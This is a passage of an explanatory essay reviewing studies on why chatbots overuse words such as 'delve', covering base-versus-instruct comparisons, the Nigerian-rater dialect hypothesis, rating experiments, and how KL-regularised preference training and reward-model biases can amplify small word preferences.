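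That something need not be vocabulary. Eight of the 21 words, including "delves", "intricate" and "underscores", make up about one in every 2,000 words of ChatGPT's abstracts. Even if post-training had lowered the score of each by ten points, a huge change, the average would have moved by only 0.005, while the shift between the two models is about 0.18. The other 13 words would have to be implausibly common to make up the difference, so most of the shift must come from other features of ChatGPT's prose, such as its sentence structure or its more common words. Juzek and Ward acknowledge that they can't attribute the result to the overused words.

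Their follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, counted words directly. They took 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020, cut each in half, and had the 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 Base and Llama 3.2 Instruct continue the first half. They then used GPT-4o to remove repetitive loops and chatty remarks such as "Certainly, here is", which left 2.3 million words from Base and 2.2 million from Instruct. Software labelled each word's part of speech and grouped its forms, so that "underscores" counted as "underscore". The table gives occurrences per million for some of the words with the largest increases.

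| Word | Llama 3.2 Base | Llama 3.2 Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 |
| generalizability | 2.4 | 78.5 |
| underscore | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |
| secondly | 6.1 | 103.4 |

The increase for "nuanced" is more than 80-fold, but that ratio is imprecise because the lower rate, 0.6 per million, amounts to only one or two occurrences in a collection of this size. A couple more would have halved the ratio. The increase itself is not in doubt, since Instruct used the word more than 100 times.

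"Radar" is on the list only because several of the sampled abstracts were about radar, and Instruct stayed on topic while Base did not. "Theanine", a compound found in tea, is probably there for the same reason. "Firstly" and "secondly" may be there because Instruct was setting out an argument for a reader, while Base was just continuing an abstract.

Juzek and Ward collected 32 words that earlier studies had named as typical of chatbots, and 28 of them were more common in Instruct's text than in Base's. The 32 include four forms of "delve" and three of "underscore", so they are not 32 independent checks, but the agreement is still strong. They also compared Instruct's continuations with the real second halves of the abstracts. Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did, and it used 813 of those significantly more often than the scientists did. The words that post-training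 made more common are therefore largely the words that distinguish the chatbot's writing from people's.

Juzek and Ward identify learning from human feedback as the most plausible cause, but the comparison alone can't support that because Instruct had also been through instruction tuning, safety training and training to use software tools. They set these other stages aside because none was known to cause overuse of words, but few people had checked. Instruction tuning could have spread any word that was common in its example answers. They therefore added an experiment with human raters to test the feedback explanation separately.

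### The study that found no effect

Mahapatra concludes the opposite, that neither instruction tuning nor preference training makes a model's style diverge further from human writing. The study covers 13 existing models and four small ones that Mahapatra trained for it. Each model wrote 1,000 texts from 15 essay prompts on subjects such as remote work and genetic engineering. Mahapatra counted 24 features, including phrases, punctuation marks, lists and headings, and divided each feature's rate in the models' texts by its rate in the Pile or Dolma.

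The conclusion depends on four pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. The average ratio rose from 8.1 to 104.6 in OLMo-1B, from 4.0 to 10.9 in Llama-3.2-3B and from 2.9 to 7.0 in Mistral-7B. It fell from 12.4 to 10.6 in Llama-3.1-8B. None of these changes was statistically significant, with *p*-values between 0.26 and 0.89.

A large *p*-value means only that the data are compatible with no change, and a test that fails to detect a thirteenfold increase is too insensitive to rule much out. The ratios also vary so widely between features that one can dominate the average. In the instruction-tuned OLMo-1B, headings marked with a hash sign were about 2,100 times as common as in Dolma, where they hardly occur. That feature alone accounts for more than four-fifths of the model's average, so the average is very weak evidence about its choice of words.

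Mahapatra's explanation is more useful than the significance test. People mostly ask chatbots for explanations and essays, so the answers draw on the formal part of the training text, as in the "in conclusion" example above. Some features also reinforce themselves, because a text that opens with a heading is likely to contain more. Both processes could operate in a base model. They would explain some of the high ratios in the study, which compares essays with collections of all kinds of documents. They don't explain the Llama 3.2 results well, because both models were continuing the same abstracts.

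One finding suggests that base models can overuse "delve" too. Of the 13 existing models, the heaviest user of "delve into" was a base model, Llama-3.1-8B, at 178 times the phrase's rate in the Pile. Measured against Dolma, the figure would be about 25. Meta has not released the training text, but Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so the text could have included web pages written by ChatGPT. Mahapatra also trained small models on the Pile, which was compiled in 2020, before ChatGPT was released. The paper gives feature-by-feature results for two of them, and neither wrote "delve into" at all. This is weak evidence, because the models are small and write clumsily, and at the Pile's rate the phrase would be expected no more than once in 1,000 texts. Still, the date of the training text matters, because a recent base model that uses "delve" may have learned it from an older chatbot's writing.

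Comparing finished chatbots has the same problems. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) measured em dashes in twelve models from five companies and attributes the differences to fine-tuning. Llama used none, while GPT-4.1 still wrote 6.97 per thousand words in long texts after explicit instructions to avoid them. Pre-training text alone can't easily explain this gap, since all these companies draw heavily on the web. But they select and mix that text differently, so comparing companies can't isolate the effect of one training step.

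### Following a model through its stages

Fully open models allow a better test because their developers publish a version after each stage of training. Parikh's count of "serendipity" rose at supervised fine-tuning and then fell. Parikh also asked each version for one-word answers in 96 categories, 20 times per category, with prompts such as "Name a tree". The table shows how often each version gave the most popular answer among 105 chatbots, such as "oak" for trees.

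| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

In all three, the largest change came at supervised fine-tuning. As with "serendipity", some of it may reflect the model learning to answer at all, so Parikh also looked at the probabilities inside the models, which can be measured without a written answer. Among the half-dozen most popular answers in each category, the base models already gave the chatbots' favourite the highest probability in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the figure was 68% both before and after fine-tuning, but the favourite's share of the probability among those answers rose from 44% to 58%.

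On this evidence, the preference comes from the base model and fine-tuning strengthens it. The preference is not simply for common words, since the chatbots' favourite was the most frequent word in general use in only 14 of the 96 categories. By that measure, "serendipity" ranked 113th out of the 122 words that chatbots gave when asked to pick any word. A base model learns which words suit a particular request, which a count of words in its training text cannot show.

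"Serendipity" fits the pattern less well, because the OLMo base model never produced it. It was also rare in the fine-tuning examples, appearing in 395 out of 2.15 million. But some of those examples involve an imaginary tool that returns a random word, and the tool returned "serendipity" most often, 21 times. If those examples are the source, a few examples that closely match a request can matter more than a word's overall frequency. However, Parikh found only a correlation, and choosing a single word is a different task from writing a paragraph.

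Peng and colleagues gave 1,061 Chinese prompts to 12 versions of open models from five families and counted the Mandarin equivalent of "not X but Y" in the responses. The phrasing became more frequent after supervised fine-tuning in all five families. It increased again after DPO in Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, the two families with a published version from that stage. In Tülu 3, the increase after DPO was about eight times the increase after supervised fine-tuning.

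Their results are weaker than this consistent direction suggests. If they leave out answers that the length limit cut short, the first increase in OLMo 2 becomes a decrease. Much of the increase in another family, MiMo, comes from answers that repeat the construction over and over. The open models also rarely use the construction. Ten of the 12 versions used it less than 0.5 times per 10,000 Chinese characters, compared with 0.94 in the human texts and between 2.4 and 8.7 in the commercial chatbots. Post-training raised the frequency, but in most cases not to the human level, so these recipes largely lack whatever causes the commercial models' overuse.

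The preference data only faintly support DPO as a cause. Among 376,910 pairs of answers used for OLMo 2, the construction appeared in 253 preferred answers and 200 rejected ones. For Tülu 3, the counts were 86 and 75 among 271,958 pairs. The construction has more chances to appear in answers that are longer or contain more Chinese. After Peng and colleagues adjusted for both, neither dataset showed a clear preference for it.

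The stage that matters may also depend on the training recipe. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measures how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ in meaning, and compares two lines of Olmo 3 that go through the same training stages in the same order but with different data. The line trained to reason at length lost 62% of the base model's variety at supervised fine-tuning and another 4% at DPO. The line trained to answer directly lost 38% and then 23%. Models that skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93%.

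That is a measure of meaning. The variety of words and short phrases held steady or increased as the answers converged in meaning. In creative writing, the reasoning line's score for this variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80. So a chatbot's frequent use of certain words does not imply that its whole vocabulary has shrunk, and a theory about lost diversity may not explain "delve". None of these studies tracks "delve" itself from one training stage to the next.

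Even if a model picks up a word during supervised fine-tuning, we would still need to know how the word got into the training examples. About 2.3 million of the examples for Olmo 3's reasoning line came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and the examples for its direct-answer line came partly from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. An open model could therefore have learned "delves" from GPT-3.5's answers without any human rater having preferred it. In that case, we would still need to explain why GPT-3.5 used the word so often.

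## Did the dialect or taste of human raters favour words such as "delve"?

GPT-3.5 had few older chatbots to copy, so the people who wrote and judged its training examples are an obvious possible source of "delve". Their taste may have favoured some characteristic words, but nobody has shown that their dialect was the reason. In the only rating experiment to include "delve", raters slightly preferred abstracts that did not open with it.

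The dialect explanation is true only if raters work in countries such as Nigeria, "delve" is more common in the English of those countries, the raters reward answers that contain it, and the model learns that preference.

### How the explanation arose

On 8 April 2024 the investor Paul Graham wrote on X about an email from a stranger proposing a project. He called the word "delve" in the email a sign that ChatGPT had written it. The post had more than 10 million views, according to BusinessDay, and many of the angriest replies came from Nigerians. The news site TheCable (2024) collected about 20 reactions. The author Elnathan John called the remark dangerous and colonial, and recalled that schools had flogged children for speaking their own languages. Uju Anya compared Graham to American and British professors who punish African students for knowing words the professors don't expect them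 to know.

One critic explained that Nigerians often use "delve" when addressing a formal gathering. Graham replied that this was the problem, since emails and essays shouldn't sound like formal speeches. Pulse Nigeria's *Nigerians blast American influencer for claiming ‘delve’ is only used by ChatGPT* points out that Graham had moved from a claim about who wrote the email to a complaint about formal language in general.

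The replies are good evidence that Graham's rule leads to false accusations. They are weaker evidence of how often people use the word, because a word can feel ordinary to people who write it only a few times in every million words.

A week later, Alex Hern linked the dispute to chatbot training in a Guardian column. Hern argued that AI companies outsource this work to places where English speakers are cheap to hire, and that "delve" is much more frequent in Nigerian business English than in England or the US. The result, in Hern's words, is a system that "writes slightly like an African". The column gives no figures for this comparison. Two days later, Willison called the idea "a pretty solid theory".

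Dialect would matter differently in the two kinds of work Hern describes. A Nigerian who writes example answers puts Nigerian usage directly into the training data, while one who compares two answers can only favour words the model has already produced.

Other writers accept that chatbots resemble African English but don't attribute the resemblance to raters. The blogger ayjay (2025), in *Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?*, quotes an article that traces it to the pre-training text. On this account, a model that learns from the whole internet will pick up some Nigerian habits because Nigeria has one of the world's largest English-speaking populations. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because "delve" was rare in the collections that researchers could search, as described in the previous section.

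Olang, in *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT* (2025), describes a client who asked for a rewrite with "a more human touch". Olang traces the style of the original to the English composition paper in Kenya's primary school leaving exam. Pupils had forty minutes, and their marks could decide which secondary school they went to. They learned to open with a proverb, link every paragraph to the next and memorise lists of "wow words", so that a character "strode purposefully" or "trudged wearily" instead of just walking.

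Olang's explanation differs from Hern's. Olang thinks that chatbots learned formal English from books, legal documents and academic papers, while Kenyan pupils learned it from an education system that the British Empire left behind. On this account, the two write alike because they learned from similar examples. That could explain why chatbots sound formal, but not why Llama's chatbot version uses "nuanced" so much more than its base model, which learned from the same books.

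### Who did the rating?

AI companies hired people in Africa, but there is little public evidence about who rated ChatGPT's answers. Hern's example is Mophat Okinyi, a former content moderator for ChatGPT in Nairobi. Moderators mostly label harmful material, so they have little opportunity to favour words such as "delve".

Wangari and Vaidyanathan, in *How Big Tech hides its outsourced African workforce*, report that outsourcing firms employ workers in 39 African countries for AI training and other digital jobs. Contracts often forbid these firms to discuss their clients. Scale AI, which supplies many AI companies with human judgments, had workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan on its Remotasks platform until March 2024, when it cut off their access. Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, bases a test described below on that date, but has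 to infer which models the Nigerian workers helped to train.

### Is "delve" more common in Nigerian English?

Juzek and Ward searched the International Corpus of English and found that no variety of English stood out. They conclude that this result does not support Hern's suggestion. But the corpus has about a million words for most varieties, which is too few to refute it.

Suppose English speakers generally use a word twice per million words. By chance, about 2% of million-word samples would contain it six times or more, so six is a reasonable threshold for calling a variety unusual. The table shows how often a sample from a variety that does favour the word would reach that threshold.

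| True rate in the variety | Expected count in a million words | Chance of finding six or more |
|---|---|---|
| Same as elsewhere | 2 | 2% |
| Twice as high | 4 | 21% |
| Three times as high | 6 | 55% |
| Five times as high | 10 | 93% |

If Nigerians used "delve" twice as often as everyone else, the search would have only about a one-in-five chance of detecting the difference. An 80% chance would require two samples of about 12 million words each. Counting each form separately, as Juzek and Ward did, makes a difference even harder to detect because "delves" and "delved" are each rarer than all the forms together.

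Hern's claim is also about business writing, and the written part of the Nigerian corpus contains only about 400,000 words. Chooi searched it for "delve" and found a rate about four times that in seven million words of American text, which seems to support Hern.

However, Chooi counted pairs of neighbouring words, so each use of "delve" was normally counted twice, once with the word before it and once with the word after. The Nigerian total of five pairs therefore represents only two or three uses, and the American total of 22 pairs represents about 11, or roughly 1.6 per million words. At that rate, a sample of 400,000 words would contain 0.6 uses on average, and about one sample in eight would contain two or more by chance. The whole difference could also have come from a single Nigerian writer who liked the word.

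The Corpus of Global Web-based English (GloWbE) is large enough for a proper test. It contains about 1.9 billion words from websites in 20 countries, including Nigeria, Ghana, Kenya, India, Pakistan and the Philippines. According to *Corpora and AI / LLMs*, an online guide to such collections, it is about 100 times the size of any other structured corpus of English dialects. Even if a country contributed only 40 million words, a word used twice per million would appear about 80 times, and doubling its rate would add another 80, which is too large a difference to mistake for chance. Counting "delve" by country in GloWbE would therefore give much better evidence than either of the searches above, although websites in different countries may cover different subjects.

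Asking a chatbot which words are typical of Nigerian English would be a poor substitute for counting how often they are used. The guide lists seven words, including "tribalistic" and "talkless", that are much more frequent in Nigeria than in 14 other countries. GPT-4o assigned five of them to Nigeria, and Gemini assigned one. The guide also reports that expressions such as "and I was like" are more frequent on Nigerian websites than on Australian or New Zealand ones, which is a reason to doubt that Nigerian English is formal everywhere.

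### Do raters reward the words?

Juzek and Ward ran their first rating experiment in 2024, with 201 recruits from India whose average age was 31. They had ChatGPT-3.5 write two abstracts for each of 200 papers. For one version, they suggested four of the 21 words in the prompt and used a script to request revisions until at least three of the 21 appeared. For the other, they banned all 21 and another 21 words like them. They then chose 30 pairs, and in half of these the version with the listed words had "delve" in its first sentence. Each recruit judged five of the 30 pairs, mixed with ten pairs in which neither version contained the words.

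After Juzek and Ward excluded careless and hurried answers, they had 607 judgments of the test pairs, or about 20 per pair. Recruits slightly preferred the versions without words such as "delve", but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.174).

In pairs where the word-heavy version opened with "delve", recruits chose the other version about 58% of the time, a significant difference from the pairs without any of the words (*p* = 0.023). In the remaining 15 pairs, they chose the word-heavy version about 52% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance in a sample this small. Juzek and Ward suspect that their recruits, who were probably young and interested in technology, had already heard about "delve" and become wary of it.

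Juzek and Ward acknowledge another weakness in the experiment, which is that forcing particular words into an abstract can spoil it. One version with many of these words, about spinal injuries, claims that its findings "surpass previous knowledge and highlight the advancements in comprehending the relationship" between blood pressure and recovery. A reader could reject that abstract because it is badly written, whatever they think of "delve".

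The timing also limits what the result can show about ChatGPT. The recruits read these abstracts after "delve" had become notorious. People who rated answers before ChatGPT's release had no reason to associate the word with chatbots, and may have liked it.

In the second experiment, reported in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward varied the vocabulary without forcing words into the text. They reduced 50 PubMed abstracts from 2020 to keywords and had Llama 3.2 Instruct write 500 versions of each. They kept versions of 90 to 110 words and discarded any that contained one of the 21 notorious words, which left 8,710.

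They then scored each version by how much it used the words that Instruct favours more than Base. Each word's score was its percentage increase from Base to Instruct, divided by 1,000, and a version's score was the sum over all its words. "Nuanced", which rose by 8,343%, added 8.3 points each time it appeared. For each abstract, Juzek and Ward paired the highest-scoring version with the lowest-scoring one. They used 30 of the pairs with the largest differences, making sure the lengths matched. The high-scoring versions averaged 7.2 points and the low-scoring ones 1.7.

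Juzek and Ward drew their 400 recruits from the Global South (broadly, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) because technology companies often hire raters there. About 90% lived in Africa and 10% in Southeast Asia, and their average age was 30. Each judged 20 test pairs and five control pairs. Juzek and Ward discarded the answers of 187 recruits, most of whom had failed the attention checks. That left 4,039 judgments, with at least 125 for every pair.

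Recruits chose the word-heavy version 52.4% of the time. A chi-square test gives *p* < 0.01, but it treats all 4,039 judgments as independent, even though each person made about 19 of them. A few people with strong tastes could therefore affect the total.

A second analysis, which allows for differences between people and between pairs, also gives 52.4%, and the paper reports *p* < 0.001. But this *p*-value comes from testing whether the share differs from zero, not from the 50% that random choices would give. The reported figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval, about 49% to 56%, includes 50%. Raters may well slightly prefer the word-heavy versions, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's *p*-values suggest.

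Recruits chose the word-heavy version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Judging by these percentages, "nuanced" appeared in about eight of the 30 pairs. Those pairs had some of the largest differences in the paper's score for favoured vocabulary, so the versions richest in such words were among the least popular. Juzek and Ward suggest that "nuanced" may have stood out to readers as "delve" did, but they had not planned this comparison and want more data before relying on it.

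Because Juzek and Ward removed every text containing "delve", "intricate", "realm" and the other notorious words, their experiment can't show that raters like any of them. It tests a preference for the less famous part of Llama's vocabulary. Readers may also have responded to other differences between the two versions, such as smoother sentences in the abstracts with more of these words. Juzek and Ward looked through the pairs and saw no clear pattern of this kind, but could not rule it out.

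### Dialect, age or haste

The 2025 experiment had no comparison group from the Global North, so even a firm preference would not show that dialect caused it. Americans or Britons reading the same abstracts might have made the same choices.

Raters may have favoured these words because of their age rather than their dialect. Raters tend to be young, and almost all of the 21 words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. Juzek and Ward therefore suggest that chatbots may have sped up an ordinary change between generations. If so, the preference should appear among young Americans but not older Kenyans.

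The preference could also come from the task. A rater who has to choose quickly between two abstracts on an unfamiliar subject may treat words like "nuanced" as a sign of quality, because judging the science would take much longer. If so, the preference should grow when raters have less time, whichever country they live in. The 2025 experiment was a poor test of this because it excluded people who answered too quickly. It also paid about $15 an hour, while many real raters work under stress for low pay. Juzek and Ward point out that researchers can't ethically recreate those conditions.

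Separating these explanations would take a large study. If one group chose the word-heavy version 52.4% of the time and another 50% of the time, an experiment would need about 6,800 judgments from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if each person made several judgments. The 2025 study kept 4,039 judgments in total.

Dialect and schooling are also hard to separate. Mala Bhargava, who writes about technology for the Indian newspaper Mint, lists "delve", "tapestry", "moreover" and "realm" among chatbots' favourite words and says Indians use many such words anyway. Olang describes a similar vocabulary in Kenya, and Graham's critics describe it in Nigeria. If all three are right, the common factor may be an idea of good English taught in schools, which raters in many countries could share. But the people who wrote in defence of these words are not a random sample,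 and nobody has tested whether raters with this schooling prefer them.

### Has a model taken on its raters' English?

Chooi tried to measure the influence of Nigerian raters on finished models by comparing two generations of Llama. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, while Nigerians still had access to Remotasks, and Llama 3.1 in July 2024, four months after they lost it. If Meta used Scale AI's workers for both, Nigerians could have helped to train Llama 2 but probably not Llama 3.1.

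Chooi gave the base and chatbot versions of each model the same sets of test questions and counted every pair of neighbouring words in the answers. Chooi then compared these counts with those from Nigerian and American writing using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two texts use every pair at the same rate and 1 when they have no pairs in common.

| Model | Distance from Nigerian text | Distance from US text |
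|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 |
| Llama 2, chatbot | 0.6946 | 0.7128 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 |
| Llama 3.1, chatbot | 0.7091 | 0.7224 |

The two base models are almost identical on this measure, which suggests that any difference between the chatbots arose in post-training. Post-training moved both models away from both the Nigerian and the American text. Llama 2 moved 0.0033 away from the Nigerian text and 0.0066 away from the American, so Chooi's description of it as moving towards Nigerian English is true only in relative terms. Llama 3.1, which Chooi describes as moving away from Nigerian English, moved slightly further from the Nigerian text than from the American.

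Contractions were among the main differences. Llama 2's chatbot favoured "it is" and "is not", which are also more frequent in the Nigerian text, while Llama 3.1's favoured "it's a" and "it's not". Chooi connects the uncontracted forms with the prestige of formal English in Nigeria, where most people learn the language at school. But young Nigerians may be less formal than this suggests. Chooi cites a survey at one Nigerian college in which 87% of students used contractions in their writing.

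This is the most direct test so far of whether raters' English influences a model's, but it has too many uncontrolled differences to settle the question. The Nigerian and American collections contain different kinds of writing, and Chooi acknowledges that this could account for the result. Meta's fine-tuning examples also changed between the two generations. Meta has not confirmed who rated the answers, and it could have reused older judgments when it trained Llama 3.1.

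The results for "delve" itself do not clearly support the dialect explanation. Post-training increased the word's rate about eightfold in Llama 2 and sixfold in Llama 3.1, but these multiples mean very little because the base models' totals were one pair and two pairs respectively. Llama 3.1's chatbot, which probably had no Nigerian raters, used "delve" more often than Llama 2's, with 12 pairs compared with seven in a similar amount of text. Chooi considers the counts too small to support a conclusion either way.

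Other research suggests that chatbots have not absorbed any African or Asian variety of English as a whole. In *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (Ugwuanyi, Mair and colleagues), the linguist Christian Mair reports that chatbots' formal English follows the American standard. When Mair asked for British English, the models couldn't keep up British spelling for more than a few paragraphs. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (Navneet, Chandra and Zhang, 2026) reports that when five models processed 1,490 texts containing features of Indian, Singaporean or Nigerian English, they systematically dropped those features.

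These findings count against the idea that Nigerian workers wrote a large share of the example answers, since such answers should have contained other Nigerian expressions along with "delve". They are weaker evidence about raters. "Delve" is standard English everywhere, so a model might use it in one of the two answers a rater compares. A distinctly Nigerian expression would rarely appear in either, so raters would have little chance to reward it.

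The dialect explanation also does not easily account for similar habits in other languages. Juzek found that GPT-4.1-mini overuses verbs meaning "emphasize" or "highlight" in most of the languages tested. The frequency of "delve" in Nigerian English cannot directly explain a habit in Korean or Romanian. A model might carry a preference learned from English-speaking raters into other languages, but that preference would have to be for a meaning or tone rather than for particular English words.

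### Shared raters without copying

Two companies that hire similar raters could end up with similar chatbots, whatever the reason for the raters' preferences. Suppose companies A and B buy judgments of their own models' answers from the same contractor. Each trains its model on the judgments it bought, and neither sees the other's data. If the raters slightly prefer answers containing "nuanced", training could make the word more common in both models. An outsider who found it in both might conclude that B had trained on A's answers, although the models had only their raters in common.

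AI companies share suppliers, and Chooi describes Scale AI as widely used among them. Outsiders have no record of which raters judged which models, so they can't tell how much of any similarity between models comes from shared raters. Juzek and Ward have the impression that ChatGPT and Llama overuse many of the same words. Shared raters could explain that, but so could ChatGPT's writing in Llama's training data.

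How many companies this could affect depends on why raters like the words. If the cause is dialect, the similarity should appear mainly among companies that recruit in the same countries, and a company that hired only Americans should be an exception. If the cause is haste, any company that pays people to make quick judgments might end up with the same words, and shared vocabulary would then be even weaker evidence of copying. We can't yet tell from the rating experiments which explanation is right.

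If two companies used the same raters, that would explain why their models favour the same words better than it would explain why the models use those words at nearly the same rate. A rater's preference can make a word more common, but the size of the increase also depends on how often the model already used the word and how strongly the developer trained on the raters' judgments. Two companies would have to make similar choices at each step to reach the same rate. Even two models from one company can differ greatly, as ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini did in their use of "delves" and "underscores".

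## Can a reward signal create a verbal habit that nobody asked for?

Yes. In April 2026, OpenAI traced ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins to a reward meant to make the chatbot playful. Nobody has traced "delve" in the same way, but the mathematics of this kind of training shows how a preference too slight for raters to notice could make a word several times as common.

### How training magnifies a small preference

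The usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model has a precise form. Let π₀ be the probability that the starting model gives a certain answer, and π the probability after training. The developer then maximises

average reward − β × average of log(π/π₀)

where both averages run over the answers that the trained model writes. The second average is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero if training has changed nothing, and it grows as the model moves away from its starting point. The number β sets the price of moving.

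At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This means that *r* − β log(π/π₀), where *r* is an answer's reward, must be the same for every answer. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the full derivation. Training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(*r*/β) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The rescaling cancels out when we compare two answers, A and B:

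new odds of A against B = old odds × exp(Δ*r*/β)

Here Δ*r* is A's reward minus B's. If raters choose A in a share *p* of comparisons, we can estimate Δ*r* by reversing the formula for the chance that a judge prefers A, which gives Δ*r* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

Recruits in the rating experiment from *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* chose the word-heavy abstract 52.4% of the time, which gives Δ*r* = ln(0.524/0.476), or about 0.096. Training would multiply the odds of a word-heavy answer by exp(0.96), or about 2.6, with β = 0.1, and by about 25 with β = 0.03. If 1% of the starting model's answers were word-heavy, training would raise that share to 2.6% in the first case and 20% in the second.

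Values of this size are realistic. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.1 as the usual setting for DPO, which aims at the same optimum. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that TRL, a widely used training library, originally set β to 0.04, which would multiply the odds by 11. In its mathematics experiments, a β of 0.04 made training break down later but gave lower accuracy than the paper's own method. A developer who wants better scores therefore has a reason to choose a smaller β, which also magnifies any accidental preference.

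### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that training reaches the optimum, though real training may stop well short of it. It also assumes that the reward model reproduces the raters' preference exactly and that the two answers are otherwise equally good.

β only has meaning relative to the scale of the rewards. If a developer multiplies every reward by ten, a β of 0.1 has the same effect as a β of 0.01 did before. Many training recipes rescale their rewards, so a β from one recipe can't be used in a calculation about another without adjusting for scale.

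The exponential also magnifies the uncertainty in the 52.4%, whose confidence interval runs from 49% to 56%. With β = 0.1, a true preference of 49% would reduce the odds by a third, while one of 56% would multiply them by 11.

The most serious problem is that the abstracts in each pair differed in many words. If five words contributed equally to the preference, each would be worth a reward of only 0.019, and training would multiply its odds by 1.2 with β = 0.1 or by 1.9 with β = 0.03. But Llama's chatbot version used "underscore" 29 times as often as its base model. For a single round of training to produce that increase, raters would have to prefer an answer with the word 58% of the time if β were 0.1, or 52.5% if it were 0.03. The experiment did not find a preference that strong for any single word.

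Supervised fine-tuning may account for some of that increase, and repeated training could account for more. If a developer runs a second round and measures the KL penalty relative to the model produced by the first, the multipliers compound, so two rounds with a multiplier of 2.6 each give a combined multiplier of about 6.8.

Raters in this process see only two answers at a time, so they can't tell that a word is becoming a habit. One "nuanced" in an answer does no harm, but the word annoys readers who meet it in every answer. Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that "rather than" is overused for the same reason. They suggest that a judge rewards an answer for stating what it is not claiming, and that the construction becomes a problem only when a reader meets it again and again.

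### What reward models favour

A reward model can also have preferences that its raters did not have, or had only weakly. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) looked for such preferences by having ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as the answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens for the models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2.

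The rankings differed widely, even between reward models from the same developer. The smallest of the ten scored "LOVE" and "felicity" highest, and it scored "sonder", a rare recent coinage, above "wonder". Across the ten models, common tokens tended to score higher than their meaning would justify. So a reward model can favour familiar words in general and also score particular words oddly.

Some of these preferences seem to come from the base model that the reward model was built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared the chatbot versions of Llama and Gemma, using the probabilities they give to words as an implicit reward. On the same question about the greatest thing ever, Llama leaned most strongly towards "Freedom" and all three sizes of Gemma towards "Love". If reward models inherit word preferences from their base models, two companies that start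 from the same open base model could reward the same words even if they hire different raters.

These experiments used one-word answers, which are very different from paragraphs. Zamaraeva and colleagues tested something closer to ordinary writing. They gave open reward models pairs of sentences that were identical except for a "rather than" clause in one of them, and the models scored the sentence with the clause higher. In public preference data, raters also favoured answers that used the construction, and telling a model to be honest made it use the construction more. The clause makes a sentence longer, so a general bias towards length could partly explain the reward models' scores.

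*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) shows how a reward model can amplify a slight imbalance in the data. The researchers examined 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, a public collection that developers have used to train many open reward models. When only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time. When only one was formatted as a list, they had chosen it 65.5% of the time.

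The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite answers to 100 questions so that the two versions differed mainly in their amount of jargon. They did the same for length, lists, flattery and vagueness. Four reward models trained on Skywork scored the pairs, and three people judged each pair. On the jargon pairs, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time, which is worse than guessing. Across all five features, the correlation between a feature and the verdict was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people.

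The result undermines the assumption that a reward model passes on its raters' preferences unchanged. If a 52% preference among raters becomes 60% in the reward model, the multiplier at β = 0.1 rises from about 2 to 58. However, the result concerns jargon rather than words like "delve" or "nuanced", and the people who judged the rewritten pairs had not made the original choices.

Developers can correct a preference once they know about it. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models on extra pairs of answers in which the one with the exaggerated feature was labeled as worse, and the models' average rate of disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. To write such pairs for jargon, though, a developer would first have to suspect that the reward model favors it.

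### The pull towards typical phrasing

Raters may also prefer whatever sounds most familiar, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling*. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers with matching correctness scores from HelpSteer, a public collection of human ratings. Answers to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get higher ratings for helpfulness.

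Zhang and colleagues model this as a reward equal to an answer's true quality plus α log π₀, where α measures the strength of the bias. They estimate α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Putting this reward into the formula above raises each starting probability to the power 1 + α/β, which is 6.7 when α = 0.57 and β = 0.1. If two phrasings are equally good and the starting model produces one of them 60% of the time and the other 40%, the trained model would produce the first 94% of the time.

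That example exaggerates the effect on a single word in a long answer. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula requires the total for the whole answer. In a 200-token answer, changing one word changes the average by only 1/200 as much as it changes the total. The power for that word is then about 1.03, and the 60 to 40 choice hardly changes. The bias could still matter a great deal for one-word answers or for a phrasing that recurs in every sentence.

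Typicality also can't easily explain "delve". It strengthens whatever was already most probable in the starting model, and the base models researchers have tested mostly used words like "delve" rarely. Typicality fits Parikh's one-word answers better, because the base models in that study often already ranked the chatbots' favourite answer first.

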